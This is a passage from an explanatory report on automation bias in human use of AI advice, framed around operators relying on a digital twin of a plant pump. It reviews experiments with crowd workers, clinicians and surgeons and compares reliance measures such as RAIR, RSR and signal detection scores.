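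Workers with the extra task also rejected fewer of the correct figures, so the extra effort made them more reluctant to reject any figure, right or wrong. It did not make them worse at the task. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66 per cent for the other workers, though this difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for workers' age, attitudes and other characteristics.

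Many plants could create the same imbalance by asking operators to justify in writing every decision to override the twin, but not decisions to follow it. If operators responded as the crowd workers did, they would follow more of the advice, both right and wrong. If the twin is usually right, the share of correct decisions might even rise, but the plant could still be worse off if one of the extra errors let a bearing seize.

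Checking the advice was easy even when the experiment made rejecting it harder, since every worker had the table on the screen. The pump's operator may have to open another program or walk across the site to find evidence against the twin, and no worker in the experiment had to decide whether a check was worth that effort.

The kind of error mattered far more than anything the researchers varied:

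| What was wrong with the figure | Share of workers who accepted it |
|---|---|
| A spelling mistake, such as two swapped digits | 18% |
| The figure belonged to another year or category | About 23% |
| The figure broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions | 69% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but workers had to understand them to notice a broken rule. The percentages come from only a few tables, so some of the gap may reflect how confusing a particular table was. Still, the pattern fits the way a twin's errors appear to an operator. A displayed flow that contradicts the flow meter is like a typing mistake, which an operator can spot by comparing numbers. A ranking based on last year's repair costs is more like a broken rule, because comparing the numbers on the screen won't reveal the error.

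Lack of knowledge also led workers to reject good advice. Just 21 per cent of workers accepted one company's correct figure, which they could recognise as correct only if they knew two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a £0.75 bonus for ranking in the top 10% for accuracy, but this did not improve their accuracy. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. The workers may also have been trying their best already, in which case a bonus could not have supplied the knowledge they lacked.

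### Workload and time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the tumour-cell study from which Jovchevski and colleagues took their 38 cases of strong automation bias, also tested the effect of time pressure. The participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with predictions from an AI. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

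The AI was a working model that made its own errors. It was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for a common genetic test. They recorded automation bias when a person's first estimate, made without the AI, was right, but the AI's estimate and the person's second estimate were both wrong.

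| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right estimates that became wrong after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average error in all estimates without the AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error in all estimates with the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI improved the estimates on average, and time pressure did not increase the number it made worse. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because the errors in those cases were larger under pressure. But each condition had only 19 such cases, and their errors varied so much that chance could easily have produced the difference, which the researchers did not test for significance.

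The rise in reliance was statistically significant. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far a person had moved from the first estimate towards the AI's:

*reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|)*

If a pathologist first estimated 20 per cent, the AI's estimate was 40 and the pathologist then changed to 35, the reliance is 15 ÷ (15 + 5), or 0.75. The score would be 0 if the pathologist had stayed at 20 and 1 if they had adopted the AI's figure.

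The 38 cases make up 7 per cent of all 560 estimates made with the AI. Pathologists who were right at first and then received wrong advice must have abandoned their correct judgement more than 7 per cent of the time, because the 560 also include all the cases in which the AI was right or the pathologist was wrong from the start.

Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, in which a number pulls a later judgement towards it, even if the number is wrong or irrelevant. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the person's first estimate and the AI's prediction. Over all images, the first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the prediction 0.44. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

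A weight near one half is not necessarily a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite an argument by Bailey and colleagues that moving about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, although people typically move only about 30 per cent of the way. The estimate of 0.44 may also be too high, since nobody repeated the task without the AI. A pathologist whose first guess was poor would probably come closer to the truth on a second look. Because the AI was often close to the truth too, this would look like movement towards the AI even if the pathologist had ignored it. A second look cannot easily explain why estimates still moved towards the AI's prediction, though less strongly, when that prediction was poor.

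Other experiments on time pressure had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one by Rice and colleagues in which people depended more on automation when time was short, and one by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less. The source of the pressure may matter. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists at work are short of time because they have many cases, not because a clock is counting down. Control room operators face similar pressure during a plant upset, when they have several alarms to deal with at once. The nearest evidence on that kind of pressure is the aviation study by Ranes and colleagues. Pilots in that study followed more prompts to use automation when they reported a higher workload, but the study did not separate good prompts from bad ones.

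### Attitudes to AI

A week before they checked the emissions tables, 1,230 of the crowd workers answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

Sceptics had the advantage partly because four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. They also rejected more of the correct figures, which would lead to more wrong decisions if the advice were usually right. Suppose a sceptic rejects 80 per cent of wrong advice and 30 per cent of right advice, while an enthusiast rejects 60 per cent of wrong advice and 10 per cent of right advice. With four errors in seven cases, the sceptic decides correctly 76 per cent of the time and the enthusiast 73 per cent. With one error in ten, which is closer to what a usable digital twin would produce,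 the sceptic is correct 71 per cent of the time and the enthusiast 87 per cent.

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, also found that people with favourable attitudes did worse. Their 295 participants, again recruited online, judged whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, which half the participants believed came from an AI and the other half from people. The researchers did not tell participants that half the predictions were wrong.

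Participants with the AI's predictions agreed with them in 76 per cent of cases when they were right and 45 per cent when they were wrong. The participants' own ability to tell the faces apart to some extent is a simpler explanation for this gap than the one Pearson and colleagues give, which is that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it when it was useful. People who judged such faces without guidance in an earlier study were right 67 per cent of the time. If they had seen the same predictions and ignored them, they would have agreed with 67 per cent of the right ones and 33 per cent of the wrong ones. Compared with this rough baseline, the AI's predictions raised agreement by 9 points when they were right and 12 when they were wrong, so there is little sign that participants could tell good guidance from bad.

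The same comparison shows why a raw acceptance rate can exaggerate automation bias. Most of the 45 per cent would have given the same wrong answer alone. An operator who follows the twin's advice to replace a sound bearing might also have replaced it without a twin.

When participants had to tell real faces from synthetic ones, whether the predictions they saw supposedly came from an AI or from people made no significant difference. Klingbeil and colleagues had found a strong effect of the AI label in their cooperation game, so people seem to defer to AI as such in some tasks but not others. Among participants with AI guidance, those with less negative views of AI were worse at telling the faces apart, but attitudes had no such effect among those with human guidance.

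Neither experiment shows that liking AI causes people to accept its errors, because the researchers could only measure attitudes, not assign them. Pearson and colleagues measured them only after the task. In an older experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency noticed more of the automation's failures, which conflicts with the idea that people with favourable attitudes are careless. An operator's general view of AI may also matter less than several years of experience with one twin. Crowd workers had only their general views to go on because they had never encountered the system before.

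### Expertise and self-confidence

Professionals accept wrong advice too. STITCHES's newsletter summary *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) gives the main figures from an experiment that Morais, Godbole and colleagues published in *Surgical Endoscopy*. Nineteen surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays, supposedly from an AI, that suggested where to cut. The surgeons accepted 60.6 per cent of the incorrect overlays (43 of 71) and 76.9 per cent of the correct ones.

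Overall, 65.4 per cent of their decisions were right. These percentages imply about 160 correct overlays, so a surgeon who accepted every suggestion without looking would have been right about 69 per cent of the time. A cut in the wrong place can do far more harm than a rejected suggestion, so this does not make blind acceptance a good policy. The surgeons also had only a still picture, whereas in an operation they could have moved the camera or felt their way forward. The acceptance rate alone does not show how many would have chosen the same wrong line without the suggestion.

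Within a profession, experience seems to make people rely on advice less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted their participants into four bands, from under five years' experience to over 15, and reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 from each band to the next. Only two people were in the lowest band, so the study shows little about beginners. Lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, since a veteran who ignores the AI altogether also rejects its good advice.

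Yesil (2026) reports in *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* that visual alerts from an AI did not make dentists more accurate and could lead less experienced dentists to agree with wrong predictions. Rosbach and colleagues cite a similar finding by Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) that less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision aid contradicted it.

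Some results suggest that expertise offers limited protection against wrong advice. DHInsights describes experiments in which doctors missed an AI's classification errors despite seeing contrary evidence. In one, patients recovered equally often with and without a treatment, but the doctors did not notice that it was useless. Lay people had done about as well in an earlier study by the same researchers. Viñas, one of the researchers, attributes the doctors' failure partly to a "causal illusion", the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. Pump operators could fall for the same illusion when a pump runs well after an unnecessary repair.

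Experts can also miss errors in an argument that sounds right. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases. The surgeons then saw reference answers written by experts and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57 per cent of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59 per cent the other way, so their first ratings had more often been too generous than too strict. An operator reading a digital twin's explanation has no reference answer to compare it with.

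Self-confidence has a smaller and less certain effect. In the tumour study, people who had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but the result was of borderline statistical significance. Wiczorek and Meyer found no link between self-confidence and following an aid. People who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence might increase dependence, but agreeing with the AI could also make people more confident. An operator's confidence after reading the twin's advice may therefore reflect the advice rather than a separate check.

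The rates of error in these experiments do not form a ranking of professionals, students and crowd workers, because each group had a different task and the researchers counted errors differently. Each experiment also resembles a control room in some ways and not in others:

| Participants | Response to wrong advice | Shared with a control room | Different from a control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons judging where to cut | Accepted 61% | Professionals judging advice in their own field | A still picture and no other evidence to consult |
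| Pathology staff estimating tumour cells | Went from right to wrong in 7% of all estimates | Professionals, a working model with real errors, limited time | One image at a time and no other duties |
| Engineering students running a spacecraft's life support | 43% and 13% accepted a wrong diagnosis | Faults to diagnose from live readings, and a repair to choose | A few hours' practice and an instruction to check everything |
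| Crowd workers checking emissions tables | Accepted 18% to 69%, depending on the error | Advice and evidence on the same screen | No expertise, and most of the scored figures were wrong |
| Crowd workers judging faces | Agreed with 45% when an AI was the supposed source | Little chance to confirm the answer elsewhere | Advice that was no better than a coin toss |

The students' task most resembles the pump case, but the surgeons and pathologists are more like the pump's operator. No experiment here gave experienced operators wrong diagnoses in a plant they knew well. The high acceptance rate among surgeons is a reason to doubt that such operators would be immune, but it is not an estimate of how often they would err.

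### How much of the decision the aid takes over

An aid can also lead people to make errors by doing more of the work. Researchers call the amount of work an aid does its degree of automation. The degree rises when the aid takes on later stages of a task or does more of the work within a stage. These stages correspond closely to the four roles of a digital twin that Agrawal and colleagues describe. A pump's twin that recommends a repair therefore has a higher degree of automation than one that only estimates wear.

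*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments to study the effects of more automation. People performed better and had a lower workload while the automation worked, but performed worse and were less aware of what was happening when it failed. These losses were most likely once an aid selected actions as well as analysing information.

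For the pump, that boundary lies between "the bearing has about three weeks left" and "replace the bearing now". An operator who receives only the forecast still has to think about spares, the standby pump and the next shutdown, and may notice while doing so that the forecast looks odd. An operator who receives a recommendation can skip that thinking. This is a plausible reason for the boundary, but performance after a failure includes both whether people accept wrong advice and how well they take over when the automation stops, which they are almost certain to notice.

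In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, the type of aid made no significant difference, though the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate one. All three aids also made the same diagnosis, and once a student had accepted it, the right repair followed almost automatically. A diagnosis from a pump's digital twin does less to determine the action, because two operators who agree about the wear can still disagree about whether to stop the pump.

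Researchers disagree about whether the overall pattern holds in real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to criticism from Kaber, accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their 18 studies by reasonable criteria, but object to using such data to predict how people will perform in any fairly complex system. They argue that complex technologies differ in kind from simple ones, and that a complex technology's behaviour emerges from how its parts interact. They think researchers should study complex settings directly and draw design principles from what they observe.

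Their objection is partly valid for a digital twin. In a laboratory, only one person has the chance to notice that the aid has failed. In a plant, a second operator may question the repair, a technician may find that the bearing is undamaged, or a written procedure may require an inspection first. Any of these could stop an error that the first operator had already accepted. But these checks could also make matters worse if each person assumes that someone else has checked the twin.

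## Appropriate reliance, measured case by case

Suppose the twin wrongly recommends "keep running", the operator leaves the pump on, and the bearing fails. The operator may have planned to replace the bearing until the twin advised against it, or may have meant to keep the pump running all along. The advice changed the outcome only if the operator had planned a replacement, but a log of final decisions looks the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers record what people think before they see the advice, then judge reliance one case at a time.

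### What makes reliance appropriate

*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. For example, a digital twin might recommend replacing a bearing immediately when vibration readings are flat. An operator who sees that the recommendation is probably wrong, but follows it because contradicting the twin feels risky, is not relying on the twin appropriately.

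Other researchers define appropriate reliance by its results. In 2008, Wang and colleagues considered a person who is right 50 per cent of the time, working with automation that is right 99 per cent of the time. They thought it appropriate for the person to always rely on the automation, because that gives the best performance. By this definition, an operator can rely on a twin appropriately without ever catching one of its errors.

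The better definition for a particular twin depends on whether its errors follow a pattern that people can recognise. If the errors are unpredictable, the operator's best policy is to follow the twin if it is right more often than the operator, and to ignore it otherwise. But if the twin is wrong mainly during heatwaves, an operator who knows this can reject some of its advice then and accept it the rest of the time. The operator and the twin might then do better together than either does alone, which researchers call complementary team performance.

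### Recording a judgement before the advice

The usual method is a two-step protocol from research on how people use each other's advice. The operator studies the case and records a first judgement, then sees the twin's recommendation and records a second. Comparing the two shows whether the operator's judgement changed after seeing the recommendation.

The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, set out three views of how to class them:

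| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
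| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view of appropriate reliance leaves out the person's judgement before seeing the advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) call this its main problem in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, because without that first judgement nobody can tell whether the advice caused an error or the person would have made it anyway.

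Schemmer and colleagues developed the appropriateness view, which counts only the four patterns in which either the person's initial judgement or the advice was right, but not both. If the twin confirms what the operator already thought, an observer can't tell whether the operator relied on the twin or on their own judgement.

In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) proposed the dominance view, which names all eight patterns by whether the outcome was good or bad and whether the person followed the advice. Some of its labels differ from ordinary usage. "Over-reliance" usually means accepting wrong advice, but here it covers any switch to the advice, so an operator who drops their own wrong diagnosis for a correct one from the system shows "beneficial over-reliance".

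All three views work best when there are only two possible answers. With more than two, the operator and the twin can give different answers that are both wrong. For example, the operator may suspect a misaligned shaft while the twin indicates a worn bearing, when the real cause is vapour bubbles in the water. An operator who keeps the shaft diagnosis has rejected wrong advice, but this would still count as over-reliance under the traditional view because the final decision was wrong.

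### Two operators and 200 recommendations

Suppose the pump's twin makes 200 recommendations, each either "replace the bearing now" or "keep running". Of these, 180 are right and 20 are wrong. Operators A and B both go through all 200 cases and make the same first judgements. They are right in 120 of the 180 cases where the twin is right, and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. Without the twin, each would be right 66 per cent of the time.

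Operator A then accepts every recommendation. Operator B keeps the first judgement whenever the twin's recommendation matches it. When the two differ, B switches to the recommendation in 48 of the 60 cases where the twin is right, and keeps the first judgement in 9 of the 12 where the twin is wrong.

| First judgement | Advice | Cases | A's right final decisions | B's right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
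| Right | Right | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 60 | 48 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 200 | 180 | 177 |

Researchers could score the two operators with any of the following measures. The last two, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), belong to the appropriateness view:

| Measure | Formula | Operator A | Operator B |
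|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 200/200 = 100% | 179/200 = 89.5% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice ÷ cases of first disagreement | 72/72 = 100% | 51/72 = 71% |
| Accuracy | Right final decisions ÷ all decisions | 180/200 = 90% | 177/200 = 88.5% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations | 20/20 = 100% | 11/20 = 55% |
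| Under-reliance | Right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations | 0/180 = 0% | 12/180 = 7% |
| RAIR | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first judgement was wrong and the advice right | 60/60 = 1 | 48/60 = 0.80 |
| RSR | Right first judgements kept ÷ cases where the first judgement was right and the advice wrong | 0/12 = 0 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

Operator A always follows the twin's recommendation, so A never catches an error and is right exactly as often as the twin. Operator B catches nine of the twin's errors but also rejects 12 correct recommendations, so B makes three fewer correct decisions than A.

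Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give a general condition for when a person's involvement improves on the advice alone. It assumes that people keep their first judgement whenever the advice agrees with it:

*RSR × cases first right with wrong advice > (1 − RAIR) × cases first wrong with right advice*

For B, the left side is 0.75 × 12 = 9 and the right side is 0.20 × 60 = 12, so the condition fails. B has some skill at spotting bad advice. When B and the twin disagreed, the twin was wrong in 17 per cent of cases (12 of 72), but 43 per cent of the recommendations that B rejected were wrong (9 of 21). With two possible answers, however, a rejection improves accuracy only when the advice is wrong, so B can beat the twin only if more than half of B's rejections are justified.

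Operator A's lead depends on the twin remaining accurate. Suppose a change in the plant leaves the twin right in only 120 of 200 cases, while both operators respond to right and wrong advice as before. A's accuracy falls to 60 per cent, below the 64 per cent A would now achieve alone, while B's falls only to 74 per cent. On these assumptions, B overtakes A once the twin is wrong in more than about 13 per cent of cases. B would lose much of this advantage if the twin's errors came from a drifting sensor that also distorted the data on B's screen. Accuracy also counts a seized bearing and an unnecessary repair as equally bad, although their consequences for the plant differ.

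Whether B's reliance is appropriate depends on the definition. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues required both RAIR and RSR to be higher than random guessing would give, which is 0.5 when there are two possible answers. B passes this test, but A fails it with an RSR of 0. In their 2023 paper, Schemmer and colleagues instead required the person and the AI together to outperform each of them alone. Neither operator meets that standard, since A only equals the twin and B is 1.5 percentage points below the twin.

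*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, lists three possible signs of excessive reliance:

- People accept a larger share of the advice than the share that is right.
- They accept wrong advice more often than right advice.
- They give up right first judgements for wrong advice more often than they give up wrong ones for right advice.

Only the first sign applies to operator A, who accepts 100 per cent of the advice from a twin that is right 90 per cent of the time. The other two apply only when an operator accepts wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice, and A accepts both at the same rate. None of the signs applies to B. But an operator could avoid the first sign without judging the advice, by rejecting every tenth recommendation.

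An acceptance rate also does not determine accuracy, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains. An operator who accepted 179 of the 200 recommendations, as B did, could be right in anything from 79.5 per cent of cases, if all 21 rejected recommendations were right, to 99.5 per cent, if 20 of them were wrong.

Some of a twin's output is a number rather than a choice, such as the weeks of life left in the bearing. For numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

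*weight of advice = |final − first| ÷ |advice − first|*

This gives the same result as the formula Rosbach and colleagues used for tumour cells, as long as the final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice. It measures how far the advice moved someone's estimate, but not whether the estimate improved.

### When a high score reflects stubbornness

RAIR and RSR are informative only as a pair. An operator who never changes a first judgement has a perfect RSR of 1 but an RAIR of 0. An operator who flips a coin at every disagreement would score about 0.5 on both.

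In a 2023 experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change theirs. The AI was normally right 86 per cent of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half its answers would be wrong. For half the participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

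| | Without highlighted words | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| RSR | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Without the highlighted words, participants switched to the AI's answer in 30 per cent of the cases where switching was right (the RAIR) and 28 per cent of those where it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the resulting RSR of 0.72 as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but because the two rates are so close, participants were apparently just reluctant to change their minds. With the highlighted words, the rates were 39 and 31 per cent, which is a somewhat clearer sign of judgement, although the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant.

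Participants had little information to judge by in this task, since they did hardly better than chance on their own. An experienced pump operator with vibration data would have more. Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they followed more of its advice, both right and wrong.

The same reluctance can be present even when agreement is high. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four medical studies with more than 300 clinicians. In one, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 scans, first alone and then with a simulated AI. The radiologists were right 79 per cent of the time alone, and the AI 80 per cent. Their final decisions matched the AI's in 71 per cent of cases, but they switched to the AI's answer in only 3 per cent. Most of the agreement could have arisen without any reliance on the AI, because two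 independent judges with these accuracies would agree on a yes-or-no question about 67 per cent of the time.

Campagner and colleagues prefer to measure automation bias as an odds ratio, a formula from the dominance view. It compares the cases in which wrong advice misled people who had been right with those in which they resisted it:

*automation bias = [misled ÷ (all cases − misled)] ÷ [resisted ÷ (all cases − resisted)]*

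A value above 1 means that wrong advice misled people more often than they resisted it. Operator B was misled three times and resisted nine times in 200 cases, which gives 0.32. Operator A never resisted, so the formula divides by zero. A matching ratio for right advice compares how often people kept a wrong first judgement with how often they corrected it. For the radiologists, the automation bias ratio was 0.02 and this second ratio was 6.94, so their problem was under-reliance.

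According to Campagner and colleagues, the odds ratio can also be more precise than RSR because it uses every case. In the pump example, however, only 12 of the 200 cases show how B responds to wrong advice when B's first judgement was right. Including the other 188 in the formula adds no information about that response.

### How little researchers agree on measures

Raees and Papangelis wanted to know which measures researchers actually use. They searched two databases for peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018 and found 22 that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The studies also used different mixtures of measures:

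| Measure | Studies that used it, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |

Research as a whole is probably more divided than this, because the review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) found that researchers who measure how people respond to both good and bad advice also report the results differently. Some give a separate rate for each, while others add the two, take their ratio or treat them as a pair.

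Even a shared name can hide different calculations. Rosbach and colleagues followed a proposal that Goddard and colleagues made in 2012, to count only the cases in which wrong advice overturns a right first judgement. They divided these by all estimates, which gave their figure of 7 per cent. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance with the same cases but divide by all first disagreements. Applied to the two pump operators, four common calculations give very different results:

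| Errors counted | Divided by | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice accepted | All wrong recommendations | 100% | 55% |
| Right first judgements given up for wrong advice | Cases where the first judgement was right and the advice wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Right first judgements given up for wrong advice | All first disagreements | 17% | 4% |
| Right first judgements given up for wrong advice | All recommendations | 6% | 1.5% |

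Operator A accepted every wrong recommendation, yet a supplier could truthfully report that wrong advice misled A in only 6 per cent of cases. A reported rate of over-reliance means little without the numbers used to calculate it. The review's formulas also need checking against the original papers, because it swaps the numerator and denominator in the weight of advice and gives a version of RSR that always equals 1.

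The conditions in the reviewed studies differ greatly from those in a control room. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. The tasks included identifying birds, solving mazes, approving loans and planning trips, but none involved running industrial equipment. Most studies measured only brief encounters with an unfamiliar system.

### What RAIR and RSR leave out

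RAIR and RSR exclude every case in which the operator and the twin agree at first. In the pump example, that is 128 of the 200 cases, including the eight in which both are wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can infer reliance from the final decision when the first judgement matches the advice.

The twin can still affect what the operator does in those cases. Suppose an operator leans towards "keep running" but plans to order an inspection to be sure. The twin also recommends "keep running", so the operator cancels the inspection, and the bearing fails. This is automation bias, but the case counts towards neither RAIR nor RSR.

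Such cases may be especially common with digital twins. If the operator's screen and the twin use the same drifting sensor, the operator's judgement and the twin's recommendation are likely to be wrong in the same way. The operator could then have an excellent RSR because the measure leaves out most of the errors that the sensor caused.

Campagner and colleagues bring back the cases where the person and the AI agree by asking people how confident they are before and after the advice. They count reliance as appropriate if confidence rises when both are right or falls when both are wrong. This can detect influence that doesn't show in the final decision, but the standard is odd. A radiologist who is already certain of a right answer cannot become more confident, so the case counts against them. And people have little reason to become less confident when an AI agrees with them, unless something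 else gives them doubts.

The scores are also hard to compare between operators, because each person's own mistakes determine which cases count. If a veteran's initial answers are wrong in only ten very difficult cases and a trainee's are wrong in 60, many of them easy, the veteran may have a lower RAIR despite making better use of the twin. A fair comparison would need enough cases of similar difficulty to rule out chance, and a reliable record of which advice was right.

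Most plants couldn't calculate RAIR or RSR from their existing logs, because operators rarely record a judgement before they see the twin's advice. If the twin displays "keep running" all day, there may be no natural moment to record one. Hiding the recommendation would only partly solve the problem, because if the screen still showed the twin's estimate of bearing wear, the operator's "first" judgement would already depend on the twin.

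Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the first judgement instead, using a model built from decisions people made without AI advice. A plant might have records of such decisions from before it installed the twin. But a model of what operators usually decided cannot show what one operator thought on a particular night, and operators may judge differently after several years of using a twin.

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's also changes how they respond to its advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray, while others had to record provisional diagnoses first. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised a diagnosis when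 the AI contradicted it. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so their reluctance to revise was not necessarily good judgement. Those who judged first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

A larger experiment found a benefit only when the AI's advice was misleading. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 160 trainee teachers to judge classroom situations either before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. Half of the 12 recommendations were misleading. In those cases, trainees who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a right final answer. When the recommendation was right, judging first made no statistically significant difference, but the range of uncertainty ran from 40 per cent lower odds to 13 per cent higher, so the experiment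 doesn't rule out a meaningful loss of accuracy.

Neither experiment involved a plant, but both suggest that a two-step test would understate how easily operators are misled in ordinary work. If Fogliato and colleagues' result carries over, the test would also understate how willing operators are to accept good advice. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that their protocol contributed to the low RAIR in the hotel-review experiment, because participants may have become attached to their first answers.

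## Discrimination between right and wrong advice

Suppose an operator rolls a die whenever they disagree with the twin, and switches to its recommendation on a one or a two. Over many cases, they will switch a third of the time whether the twin is right or wrong, giving an RAIR of 0.33 and an RSR of 0.67. An operator who switches on every number except six would have an RAIR of 0.83 and an RSR of 0.17. The second operator relies on the twin much more, but neither can tell its good advice from bad.

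### Adding the two rates

For anyone who switches at a fixed rate *p* whenever they disagree with the advice, the two scores always add up to 1:

*RAIR + RSR = p + (1 − p) = 1*

Discrimination is the degree to which acceptance depends on whether the advice is right. Only a sum above 1 indicates discrimination, and the amount above 1 equals the rate at which a person switches to right advice minus the rate at which they switch to wrong advice.

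Operator A, who accepts everything, scores 1 + 0 = 1.00. Operator B scores 0.80 + 0.75 = 1.55. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, the sums were only 1.02 without highlighted words and 1.08 with them. A sum below 1 would mean that wrong advice persuaded people more often than right advice did, which could happen if a twin's errors looked especially plausible.

Small samples make the sum unreliable. B's RSR comes from only 12 cases, and one more error would lower B's sum from 1.55 to 1.47.

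### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes how people tell a signal from noise under uncertainty. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) notes that Langer and colleagues have used the theory to study how people detect an AI's errors.

Applied to the pump, the theory is that when the operator disagrees with the twin, they judge how convincing its advice looks from the vibration data, the sound of the pump and anything else they know. Right advice looks more convincing on average, but some wrong advice looks convincing too. If we plotted how convincing each recommendation looked, right and wrong advice would form two overlapping bell curves. In the simplest version of the theory, the curves are equally wide. The operator switches to the twin's advice whenever it looks more convincing than some threshold.

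Two numbers describe this operator. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Wiczorek and Meyer used the same index for telling faulty products from intact ones. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative criterion means the operator switches readily, and a positive one means the operator is hard to persuade.

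Both numbers come from two rates. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the operator switches to, which equals RAIR. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator switches to, which equals 1 − RSR. A function called *z* converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]*

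For operator B, *z*(0.80) is 0.842 and *z*(0.25) is −0.674, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.52 and a close to neutral criterion of −0.08. The formula gives no value for operator A, because *z* is infinite at a rate of 100 per cent. Operator A may recognise bad advice but never act on it.

A person can change the threshold without getting any better or worse at recognising errors. The table shows what would happen to B in the 72 disagreements, 60 of them with right advice, if B's sensitivity stayed at 1.52:

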